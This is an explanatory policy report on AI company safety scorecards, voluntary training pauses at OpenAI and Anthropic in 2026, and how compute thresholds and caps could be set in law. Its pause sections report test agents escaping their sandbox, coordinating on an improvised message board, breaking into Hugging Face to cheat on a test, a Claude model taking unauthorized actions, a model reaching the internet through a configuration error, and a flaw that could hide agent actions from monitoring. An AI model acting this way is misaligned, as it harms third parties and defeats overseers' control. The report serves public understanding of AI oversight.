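"Existential safety" means preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. It was the weakest area across the industry.

The index mostly measures companies against the experts' idea of good practice, not against the companies' own promises. Companies get credit on one indicator for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence that the institute organized, and on another for answering the institute's survey. Mistral, which lets users download and modify its models, told the news agency AFP that the index's framework doesn't suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. That may be a fair complaint about some of the indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has not published the safety framework it promised at Seoul.

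One advantage of this broader approach is that it can catch a company that weakens its promises. Suppose a company makes ten promises and breaks two, for a score of 80%. If it withdraws those two, it will score 100% the next year without changing its behavior. To avoid this, anyone scoring compliance should keep the original list of promises and record withdrawals separately. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting alternative.

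### What the scores leave out

Both scorecards mainly measure what companies disclose. Of the eight White House commitments, only the one on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven in private and scored zero on them. Scores can also be too high. The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. A company that writes a lot about safety will therefore tend to score better than one that does the same work and writes little.

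Scorecards are also only one part of holding a company to account. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a standard political science account of accountability with three requirements: outsiders can observe what the company does, a competent body can make it explain itself, and that body can impose consequences. A scorecard helps with the first, and only as far as companies publish what they do. Outside auditors, such as those that six companies agreed to hire under the September 2026 accord, could see more than companies publish.

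When a promise is vague, the score depends on the scorer's definition about as much as on the company. The White House signatories promised to protect children without saying how. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point because it works with two child-protection organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. Vagueness can also lower a company's score. No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a $2 million fund for AI education, but the researchers rejected it as evidence for OpenAI because the fund's description covered what AI can do and not its limits or effects.

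The most important problem in judging voluntary restraint is that a company may have promised what it was already doing. Some of the evidence in the White House study is older than the promises. Meta's points for research on social problems and for AI education are based on documents from 2022, and Salesforce's point for protecting children is based on one from 2019. These companies did what they said they would do, but the promises can't have caused it. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to show what they changed because of it. Without something like that, you can't tell from a high score whether the commitment had any effect.

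### Do companies keep only the promises that pay?

People often suspect that companies keep the commitments that help their business and neglect those that only cost money. The commitment on public reporting is a fairly good test of this, because all seven of its indicators measure whether a company published something. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also advertises the models. Fifteen listed prohibited uses, which may help to protect them from legal claims. Only five reported tests for severe dangers, and only five reported the results of adversarial testing. This pattern fits the suspicion well, since running the tests costs money and the results may be embarrassing.

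Other results fit less well with the idea that companies keep the commitments that are good for business. Twelve companies published some safety research or tools, although a single piece of research was enough to earn credit. Twelve reported limitations of their models. The eight companies that make audio or image models scored about 84% on marking AI-generated content, even though marking brings in little obvious revenue.

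Weight security is the hardest result to reconcile with the suspicion that companies kept the promises that served their interests. Weights are among a developer's most valuable assets, and a theft would give them to a competitor, so this should have been one of the best scores, but it was the worst. The likely explanation is that many companies protect their weights without describing how. The White House scores therefore support a narrower claim, that companies publish what they benefit from publishing. They are much weaker evidence of what companies do in private.

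The weakened pause pledges are better evidence that companies are less likely to keep promises that are hard to keep, because the companies changed those pledges in public. A pause is probably the hardest promise for a frontier developer to keep, and the four highest-ranked companies in the index all loosened theirs as their models became more capable. They may have had other reasons, such as doubts about whether pausing alone would help. Even so, a company may not keep an easy promise once it becomes hard, and a high compliance score from before then is little evidence that it will.

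## How to judge a voluntary slowdown

By the middle of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both loosened their pledges to pause, but both still slowed down, with four pauses or delays between them from July to December. The industry calls this **pacing**, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. You can't tell from a headline how much a company has slowed, so it helps to ask the same five questions about each slowdown.

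| Question | OpenAI, August | Anthropic, August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped? | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release; the largest planned run | Some hacking tests and high-risk training | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | The start of training for the next model; general release of some others |
| What continued? | Smaller training runs and product work | Other training | Tests of OpenAI's own defenses | Smaller research projects |
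| For how long? | Two weeks, but longer for the largest run | Several weeks | 11 days | At least six weeks |
| Who could verify it? | No outsider that OpenAI named | No outsider that Anthropic named | Two outside groups studied OpenAI's security but had not verified its fixes | Outside evaluators inside the company, at least in part |
| What did rivals do? | Anthropic said that it needed no pause | OpenAI paused too | OpenAI did not know what standards they followed | None appears to have announced a matching delay |

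### The Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's first pause

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The agents got online anyway, exchanged tips on a message board they had improvised inside third-party software that OpenAI hosted internally, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they were mainly trying to cheat on the test by finding its answers.

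OpenAI already used software to monitor much of its training, but not these tests. It estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. One team had noticed agents using a message board in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July didn't realize what was happening. OpenAI detected the activity on July 19 and disclosed its part in the break-in two days later.

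Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It then let work resume gradually. On August 7 it concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking, and on August 18 it announced its slowdown. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning was only part of the slowdown. Much of the work on Astra was still waiting for more secure systems on August 18, and the largest planned run was still on hold on August 26.

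The reason for the pause is less clear. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face incident had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. But OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically," as Fortune reported, and also pointed to Astra.

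Why OpenAI paused affects when outsiders can expect it to pause again. If it paused because of its Preparedness Framework, a written rule worked, and outsiders could expect the same when another model reaches the Critical level. If it paused because of the break-in, it may not pause again until another incident. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), so the rule might change even if it worked in August.

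METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, independently investigated why the models had behaved as they did. But OpenAI did not name any outsider in its August announcements who had checked which training runs had stopped.

### The employees' letter and Anthropic's August pause

On July 28, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a statement, Pacing the Frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development, according to CNA, a Singaporean news outlet. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it. OpenAI replied that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future," and three weeks later it announced that it was doing so.

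The signers addressed the government because they thought that no company could slow down alone without losing ground to its competitors. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, even though all of them would be better off if all held back. If that were the only factor, no company would have paused. One explanation is that a company loses little from a short, partial pause and more as the pause grows longer. Another is that a company whose agents have just broken into someone else's systems has to repair its security anyway, so it loses less by pausing than it seems to.

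Anthropic's first pause was harder for outsiders to see. On August 14, the company said that developers who followed the safeguards in its new 186-page report would not need to pause their most capable models. About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The pause followed two incidents that came to light in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a hacking test at the UK AI Security Institute.

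Anthropic said that it had paused some training environments to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated systems in which models run, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The Azerbaijani news agency Report, citing Axios, adds that most of the training later resumed. Given the dates, part of this pause was probably under way when Anthropic said in mid-August that no pause was necessary. The August statement is compatible with the pause because it concerned a general pause on the most capable models. But anyone comparing the companies that month would have concluded that OpenAI had paused and Anthropic had not.

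Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now runs an AI standards nonprofit, told Nolan that these pauses were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down." Neither August pause met that standard, because each company decided for itself when to stop and start again, and the public found out afterwards.

### A joint call, a second pause and an accord

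*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 12, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and Amodei thought a more capable swarm of agents, as badly behaved as the one in July, could cause catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months. By pacing, he meant that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders should confirm this, not that training should halt.

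He proposed that that confirmation come from **embedded evaluators**, outside assessors with access to a developer's systems similar to an employee's. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks similarly. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for other companies. The plan's other two steps, coordination among companies in democracies and then with authoritarian governments, depend on other people.

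*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all backed the essay within nine hours. Their posts supported its general direction, but Hassabis wrote that the details still needed work, and none of the posts Berkowitz quotes includes a length of delay or a date.

OpenAI's second pause began about a week later. One of its research models had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This time OpenAI stopped both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI used, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI repaired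 the flaws and ended the pause on October 1, after 11 days, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports.

This pause was broader than the one in August, and OpenAI made its end depend on particular repairs. But OpenAI did not announce it had resumed until October 23, so for three weeks the public could reasonably have believed the pause was still on. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research reported on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

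OpenAI later wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that it had made such decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. It gave this as a reason for shared limits based on a common measure of capability.

While OpenAI's training was still on hold, its president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House accord of September 29. The other signers were President Trump and the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceXAI. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* quotes the accord's central principle, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely." The companies promised controls on training as well as release, including making sure that models don't hack into other systems.

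That responds directly to what happened in July. But signing didn't require anyone to slow down, and the principle of separate responsibility is nearly the opposite of what the employees had asked for in July, a way for companies and countries to slow down together. The accord may still help in judging later slowdowns, because the promised outside auditors could check whether a company stopped what it claimed to have stopped, if the companies hire them to examine that.

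### Anthropic's November delay

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the stage before reinforcement learning. No incident prompted the decision, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei presented the delay as a way for the company to hold itself to a higher standard.

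The three earlier slowdowns had all followed something going wrong. After the August pauses, a popular AI commentator, whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, wrote that next time companies should act before losing control of their models. Anthropic came closer to doing so in November. It also seems to have gone beyond its own written policy, which requires a delay only in certain competitive situations.

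Anthropic has given a fairly detailed account of how it is using the time. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety and security work. It has also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. The reassignments make the delay more credible, because Anthropic would lose those employees' previous work even if it moved them only for show.

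Smaller research projects continued, however, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. Anthropic postponed the general release of some advanced models and restricted internal use of one, but it had announced two others, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on November 9. OpenAI has since released Astra, the model at the center of its August slowdown. Customers therefore kept getting more capable models throughout, as you would expect from a delay in pretraining, which mostly affects models still months from release.

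Anthropic will also experiment with a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained, more capable model to help build the next one. This limits internal use, which the company had previously promised mainly to report on. Amodei wants a law to require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days.

Outsiders have a better chance of verifying these steps than the earlier ones, because embedded evaluators had started work at Anthropic by November. The evaluators may not see everything, though. Zvi writes that developers have not given evaluators the same access as employees, partly to protect their intellectual property. To confirm a delay, an evaluator would need to see the original training schedule and the records of what the computers did instead. Without the schedule, outsiders can't rule out that part of the six-week delay would have happened anyway, for example because the hardware or data wasn't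 ready.

### What a delay is worth

Amodei calls six weeks substantial. One way to check is to ask how much AI normally improves in that time. METR tracks the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that AI models complete half the time. In November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, it estimated that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. Over a delay of *t* months it therefore grows by a factor of

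2^(*t* / 3.6)

Six weeks is about 1.38 months, and 1.38 ÷ 3.6 is about 0.38, so the factor is 2^0.38, or 1.3. Suppose that the best models can do 20-hour tasks when the delay begins:

| Delay | Growth factor | Length of task at the end, on trend |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's trial wait) | 1.1 | 22 hours |
| 6 weeks (Anthropic's pretraining delay) | 1.3 | 26 hours |
| 60 days (lower end of Amodei's proposed law) | 1.5 | 29 hours |
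| 90 days (upper end) | 1.8 | 35 hours |
| 1 year | 10 | 200 hours |

OpenAI's pauses of two weeks and 11 days each come to about 1.1. A delay of a given length also holds back more progress than it used to. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so a six-week delay in late 2026 may hold back as much progress as a delay of about twelve weeks in late 2025.

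These figures can be used to compare delays, but nobody has measured whether a delay has this effect. METR's trend follows the best models from all developers, mostly on software tasks, so it doesn't show how much one company gives up by waiting. If only Anthropic waits, progress at the frontier may hardly slow. Anthropic may also recover some of the lost time, because its researchers are still improving their methods on smaller projects. A training run that starts in January with better methods could produce a better model than one that started in November. The estimate could also be too low, because a delayed model starts helping to build its successor later.

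The 14-day wait applies again each time Anthropic trains a more capable model. If Anthropic trained four such models in a year and each wait delayed the next model by the full 14 days, the total delay would be 56 days, equivalent to a factor of about 1.4. But if researchers could spend the 14 days on other work they needed to do anyway, the wait might cause almost no delay. The table assumes that all work stops, so its figure is roughly an upper limit for a single wait.

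Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it well. Six weeks is about an eighth of the shorter period. He puts the American lead over Chinese developers at 6 to 12 months at most, and argues that democracies can't safely slow down by more than their lead. By his figures, American companies could safely gain a year at most, the least he hopes for, even if they all slowed down together. This is why his plan also needs an agreement with China. Zvi thinks the lead is larger, which would allow a longer slowdown.

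### Caution, marketing or a bid for favorable rules

People have interpreted these slowdowns in at least three ways. The simplest reading is that the companies were worried. OpenAI's two pauses followed specific security failures, and the second ended once it had made specific repairs. Altman also postponed OpenAI's share sale, saying the company had too much safety work to do and would do it better in private ownership. Anthropic was slow to publicize its August pause, which suggests that it didn't pause for publicity.

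A developer may slow down both out of concern for safety and to keep its staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs an AI safety nonprofit, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, and that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior people in safety roles had already left.

The second reading is that the slowdowns were marketing before a share sale. Both companies were reportedly preparing to go public at valuations around a trillion dollars, and Nolan describes them as competing to look the most attentive to safety. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% in a day when it announced its delay, 11 days after they began trading. The rise suggests that investors did not see the delay as a serious loss, though other news may have contributed, and a one-day rise can't show why the company acted.

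Other parts of the timing fit this reading badly, since OpenAI gave up its sale for the year and Anthropic's longest delay came after it had raised its money. Reputation is still a possible motive, and Amodei is open about it. He writes that careful practices attract recruits and sometimes customers, and that rivals copy them for that reason. On this view, a slowdown can be both sincere and good for business.

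A third reading is that the companies wanted to shape the law. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic in September to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture," meaning an attempt by companies to get rules that favor them. Some evidence supports this reading. OpenAI helped word the employees' letter, and both companies endorsed it within hours. Amodei asked governments to require other developers to match a step Anthropic was already taking. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. At the time, Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a forced pause.

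Anthropic has since partly met Sacks's challenge by delaying its next model when no law required it to. OpenAI's September pause is weaker evidence of voluntary restraint, because the company had a security hole to close. Amodei is also asking for a legally required wait at least four times as long as the one Anthropic is trying out, and it would restrict his own company too. That makes it unlikely that Anthropic only wants to turn its existing habits into law. It doesn't rule out self-interest, because a large developer could still gain from such a law if smaller rivals found it harder to comply.

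The evidence seems to fit a mixture of motives best, with security worries probably the main cause of OpenAI's pauses. The mixture matters to anyone deciding whether to rely on voluntary slowdowns because the motives would fade under different conditions. A company that slows down to please investors may stop when they lose patience, and one that hopes to influence a bill has less reason to continue once the bill has passed or failed. Anthropic says it will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. An extension would be costly, especially if a rival had released a better model by then, so Anthropic's decision on whether to extend should be better evidence of its motives than the original announcement was.

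## How to set a compute limit

A legal limit doesn't depend on a company's motives, but its drafter must decide what quantity to count, where to set the limit, whom to cover and how the limit can change. So far, all the compute figures that governments have put into law are thresholds. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the first in operation was the one in President Biden's 2023 order.

| Law | Number | Whom it covers | What passing the number triggers |
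|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023 (revoked in January 2025) | 10^26 operations in training; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data; 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster | Any company with such a model or cluster | Reports to the federal government on training, security and safety tests, or on the cluster's location and size |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP in training | Developers of general-purpose models for the EU market | Notice to the Commission; testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports |
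| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations in training | All developers above the number, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Reports on new models and serious incidents; above the revenue line, a published safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 operations in training | Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | A published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours |

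The American texts use the term "operations" because they count whole-number arithmetic as well as FLOP. If they counted only FLOP, a developer could avoid the threshold by having its chips calculate in whole numbers.

### Total compute or speed

Proposals for caps mostly come from drafts of international agreements. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, of which four include specific numbers, those by Scher, Al Ramiah, Miotti and Aguirre (three of them with colleagues). These four would cap a training run at between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, and some would also limit speed to 10^19 or 10^20 FLOP/s. Aguirre proposes the highest cap on a training run, and Scher and colleagues propose the lowest. Their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is meant to postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades.

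Dividing a cap on total compute by a cap on speed gives the shortest time in which a run can reach the total. At 10^20 FLOP/s, a run of 10^27 FLOP takes 10^27 ÷ 10^20 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days.

| Size of training run | Time at 10^19 FLOP/s | Time at 10^20 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 12 days | 1.2 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 116 days | 12 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 3.2 years | 116 days |

A speed cap therefore delays large runs without forbidding them. The delay may still deter a developer, since a model that takes three years to train will be built with three-year-old methods by the time it is finished. The law also has to specify whether the cap applies to peak speed or to the speed that chips actually achieve. If it applies to peak speed and the chips achieve 40% of it, every duration in the table becomes two and a half times as long.

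A cap on computing speed is easier to check from outside than a cap on total compute, because an inspector can count the chips in a building and multiply by the speed of each. Checking a total requires records of what the chips did. This advantage shrinks for companies that also run models for customers. A developer with a million H100 chips has a peak speed of about 10^21 FLOP/s, ten times the higher cap, even if it trains nothing. A speed cap that applied only to training would require the same records as a cap on the total.

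The law also has to specify which chips count together. Biden's order counted machines together if they were in a single data center and joined by fast connections. A developer could stay below a cap written that way by dividing a training run between two sites, so a cap should probably cover all the chips used to train one model, wherever they are.

### What a pretraining total leaves out

Early proposals could treat pretraining compute as a model's total compute because pretraining used to account for nearly all of it. That assumption is no longer safe, for three reasons.

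If a law caps training at 10^26 FLOP but counts only pretraining, a developer could stop pretraining at 9 × 10^25 and then use as much compute again on reinforcement learning. This gap is easy to close, and California's SB 53 does so by counting later training toward the total. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set a separate threshold for later training. According to Pistillo and colleagues, it would have covered a model made by fine-tuning (further training) an already covered one if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

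Inference, the compute that a model uses when it runs, is a harder problem. A developer can have a model reason for longer, or produce many answers and pick the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answered in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it calculates for longer at each answer. The developer then pays for the extra compute every time somebody uses the model, which is expensive with millions of customers but may be cheap for someone with a few very valuable tasks, such as finding a flaw in a bank's software or designing the next AI model. None of the compute thresholds that Ansari reviews, including the EU's, attaches any duty to inference.

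The third gap is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. For example, a large model with 10^12 parameters uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP to generate 10^12 tokens of training text, at two operations per parameter for each token. Training a small model with 10^10 parameters on that text takes 6 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is less than a hundredth of the EU threshold. Even if the law also counts the compute used to generate the text, the total is only about a fifth of the threshold. The small model would exceed the threshold only if the law also counted some of the compute used to train the large one.

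Governments could add rules on inference, but these also have limits. Ansari rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict how models run, and finds that commercial providers already use the underlying technology for fifteen. None of the twenty works against a state that runs the models itself and wants to cheat. These methods are also less effective when people run models on their own computers, where no provider can monitor them.

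### Is compute a good enough proxy?

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly agree that compute is an imperfect measure of danger. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that it was still the most suitable measure for deciding which models deserve a closer look. More capable models tend to use more compute, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to base a model's safeguards on tests rather than on compute alone.

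Pistillo and colleagues make much the same case. They add that developers can't train a model without compute, and that its cost keeps small companies and universities below the threshold, so they don't need a special exemption. They also want any threshold to come with a way to update it. In 2023, Microsoft also suggested that a compute threshold might be the best option then available, and OpenAI's leaders proposed a threshold based on capability or on resources such as compute.

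Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, has made the best-known case against compute thresholds. As Ansari summarizes it, Hooker thinks they are shortsighted because they rely on a stable link between training compute and risk. In Hooker's view, that link keeps changing, more compute doesn't always mean more risk, and risk depends heavily on how people use a model after training. A threshold could therefore burden a harmless large model and miss a dangerous small one.

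Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter, while Hooker's objection is strongest against relying on them as the main protection. These positions disagree less than they appear to, because they concern different uses of a threshold. Ansari takes a position between them, calling thresholds necessary but not sufficient.

The dispute matters more for caps than for thresholds. Catching a harmless model means some unnecessary paperwork under a threshold, but under a cap it means nobody gets the model. A cap may also stop one developer while allowing another, just below the limit, to build a more dangerous model. Hooker aimed the argument at thresholds, but it is stronger against caps. A supporter of caps can reply that a rough limit is acceptable if the danger is extreme and no better measure is ready.

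### Where to put the number

A cap can be fairly high if it is meant to stop anyone from building much more capable models than today's, but a cap meant to leave a wide margin of safety has to be lower, and may be less than the compute used to train models that people already use. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which is 38 times the cap in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

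A low number is also harder to enforce, because it takes fewer chips to break the rule. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts, which is enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. At 40% of peak speed, a hidden site with that many chips performs 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s. It would take this long to break each cap:

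| Cap | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 29 days | 290 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 290 days | 8 years |

Satellite images could provide much of the evidence needed to enforce a cap of 10^26 operations. To enforce a cap of 10^24, inspectors would have to find sites with a thousand chips or fewer, which look much like ordinary buildings. They would need other evidence, such as sales records and reports from whistleblowers, but smaller sites also leave less of it.

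Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as the limit falls. Watching known data centers and tracking new chips from the factory remain effective at lower limits, though they cost more as more organizations become able to break the rule. Hidden chips are mainly a problem for international agreements, because a national government regulating a few large companies already knows roughly where most of their chips are. Smuggled chips, however, are a problem even for national rules.

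### Whom to cover

A compute threshold alone covers anyone who exceeds it, including a university or a government laboratory. Legislators have added two kinds of financial test to narrow who is covered, and each has a weakness.

California's SB 53 uses revenue to decide which developers have the heaviest duties. This spares small firms, but a new company can raise billions of dollars and train a frontier model before it sells anything. Such a company would still have to report on its models and on serious incidents, but it wouldn't have to publish a safety framework.

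Pistillo and colleagues note that the final version of SB 1047 covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. A fixed cost threshold becomes looser as computing gets cheaper. Suppose a run of 10^26 operations costs $120 million one year and $80 million two years later. The bill would have covered the first model but not the second, even though the second would probably be more capable because its developer had better methods. The cost threshold would have to be lowered regularly to keep covering training runs of the same size.

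The more a rule demands, the fewer developers it should cover. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make developers that use more than 10^26 operations hand over code, training data and model weights on request. It would also bar them from releasing their models until they complied, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Few small developers could manage that. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology news site, reports that Amodei also wants his proposed law to apply only to frontier companies.

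### How a fixed number loses force

A fixed cap loosens as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years a fixed cap permits as much as

*g*^*t*

times that compute would have permitted at the start. If efficiency triples every year, the factor after two years is 3^2 = 9. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would then allow a model that would have taken 9 × 10^26 when the law passed.

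Tripling is close to Epoch AI's 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. That estimate comes from models released up to 2023, and progress has since sped up. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) adds that METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. The same month, METR used OpenAI's figures for how well its models predict text to calculate that their errors had shrunk about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

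Both of METR's figures include the effect of more compute as well as better algorithms, so neither is an estimate of *g*. The first can still show how much the answer might change. If the pace of algorithmic progress has also doubled, *g* rises from 3 to 9.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Cap's effective size after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 9 times | 27 times |
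| 9 times | 9 times | 81 times | 729 times |

For a law written in late 2026, the first row is better treated as a low estimate than as the expected one. A strict cap might also slow the search for better algorithms, but perhaps not by much. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* found that about half of the past advances it examined would have been possible with only eight H100 chips.

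To hold the ability of permitted models constant, the cap has to fall each year by the same factor that efficiency rises. A cap that starts at 10^26 would need to reach 10^24 after a little over four years if efficiency triples yearly, and after about two years if it grows ninefold. At that level, as the table of hidden sites shows, a developer could exceed the cap in a month with a thousand chips. A cap can therefore work for some years, but it eventually becomes either too loose to matter or very hard to enforce.

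A threshold is under pressure from both sides. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because smaller runs become dangerous. But developers also use more compute each year, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier, and this is a reason to raise it. Someone has to decide which matters more, so it is important who can change the number:

- In the EU, the Commission can amend the threshold without a new law. It can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.
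- In California, a state department reviews the definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them.
- Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but Biometric Update notes that it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution.

Requiring a vote protects developers from an agency that keeps tightening the rule, but it also makes the cap likely to be out of date. If Congress took two years to act, a cap would have loosened at least ninefold at the rates above. One compromise would be to write a yearly reduction into the law and let the agency adjust it within set limits.

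### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act forbids

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, combines a permanent ban based on an AI system's abilities with a temporary pause based on a compute threshold.

Sanders and Casar's official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes a system that exceeds human ability and doesn't mention one that only matches it. The difference could matter a great deal in court, since a system might match people at most tasks well before it surpasses them.

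The House bill would pause work on "advanced" AI systems, which it generally defines as those trained with at least 10^25 operations. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one not yet released, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. The department's secretary would adjust that threshold every year.

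This is the same number as in the EU AI Act, but it would be a cap during the pause. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, calls it a "hard computational ceiling." It would stop developers from training even a new model the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

The permanent ban also covers systems with any of six "precursor" traits, which show how hard it is to define a limit by ability. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Reason, a libertarian magazine, points out that the bill's sponsors have said today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. On that reading, the bill would outlaw models that millions of people already use, and a company's staff could go to prison for reckless violations. Even if the most capable models should be illegal, as the sponsors might answer, a developer needs to know before it starts training whether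 the result will be lawful. It could determine that from a compute limit, but not from the words "greatly accelerate".

The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, so the bill may get more attention in 2027, but the Trump administration opposes mandatory licenses for new models.

### Rules on what compute is for

A compute allocation rule could slow development without capping a company's total compute. *How to pace the US frontier*, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project wrote shortly after the employees' letter of July 2026, proposes that frontier developers use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish. That leaves at most 5% for everything else, including training new models.

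A company with 100,000 H100 chips could do a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 29 days using all of its compute, or about 580 days using 5% of it. If the company grew to ten times as many chips, 5% would be enough to finish the run in about 58 days, so the percentages would have to change as companies grow. The AI Futures Project recommends that the government measure what frontier models can do and adjust the percentages accordingly.

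The customer share keeps money coming in, so the rule costs companies less than leaving chips idle would. But a developer could evade the rule by selling computing time to a friendly firm posing as a customer, having that firm generate training data, and buying the data back. The AI Futures Project would therefore bar developers from buying AI-generated data from outside or training on customers' data. Embedded evaluators would check compliance with both rules.

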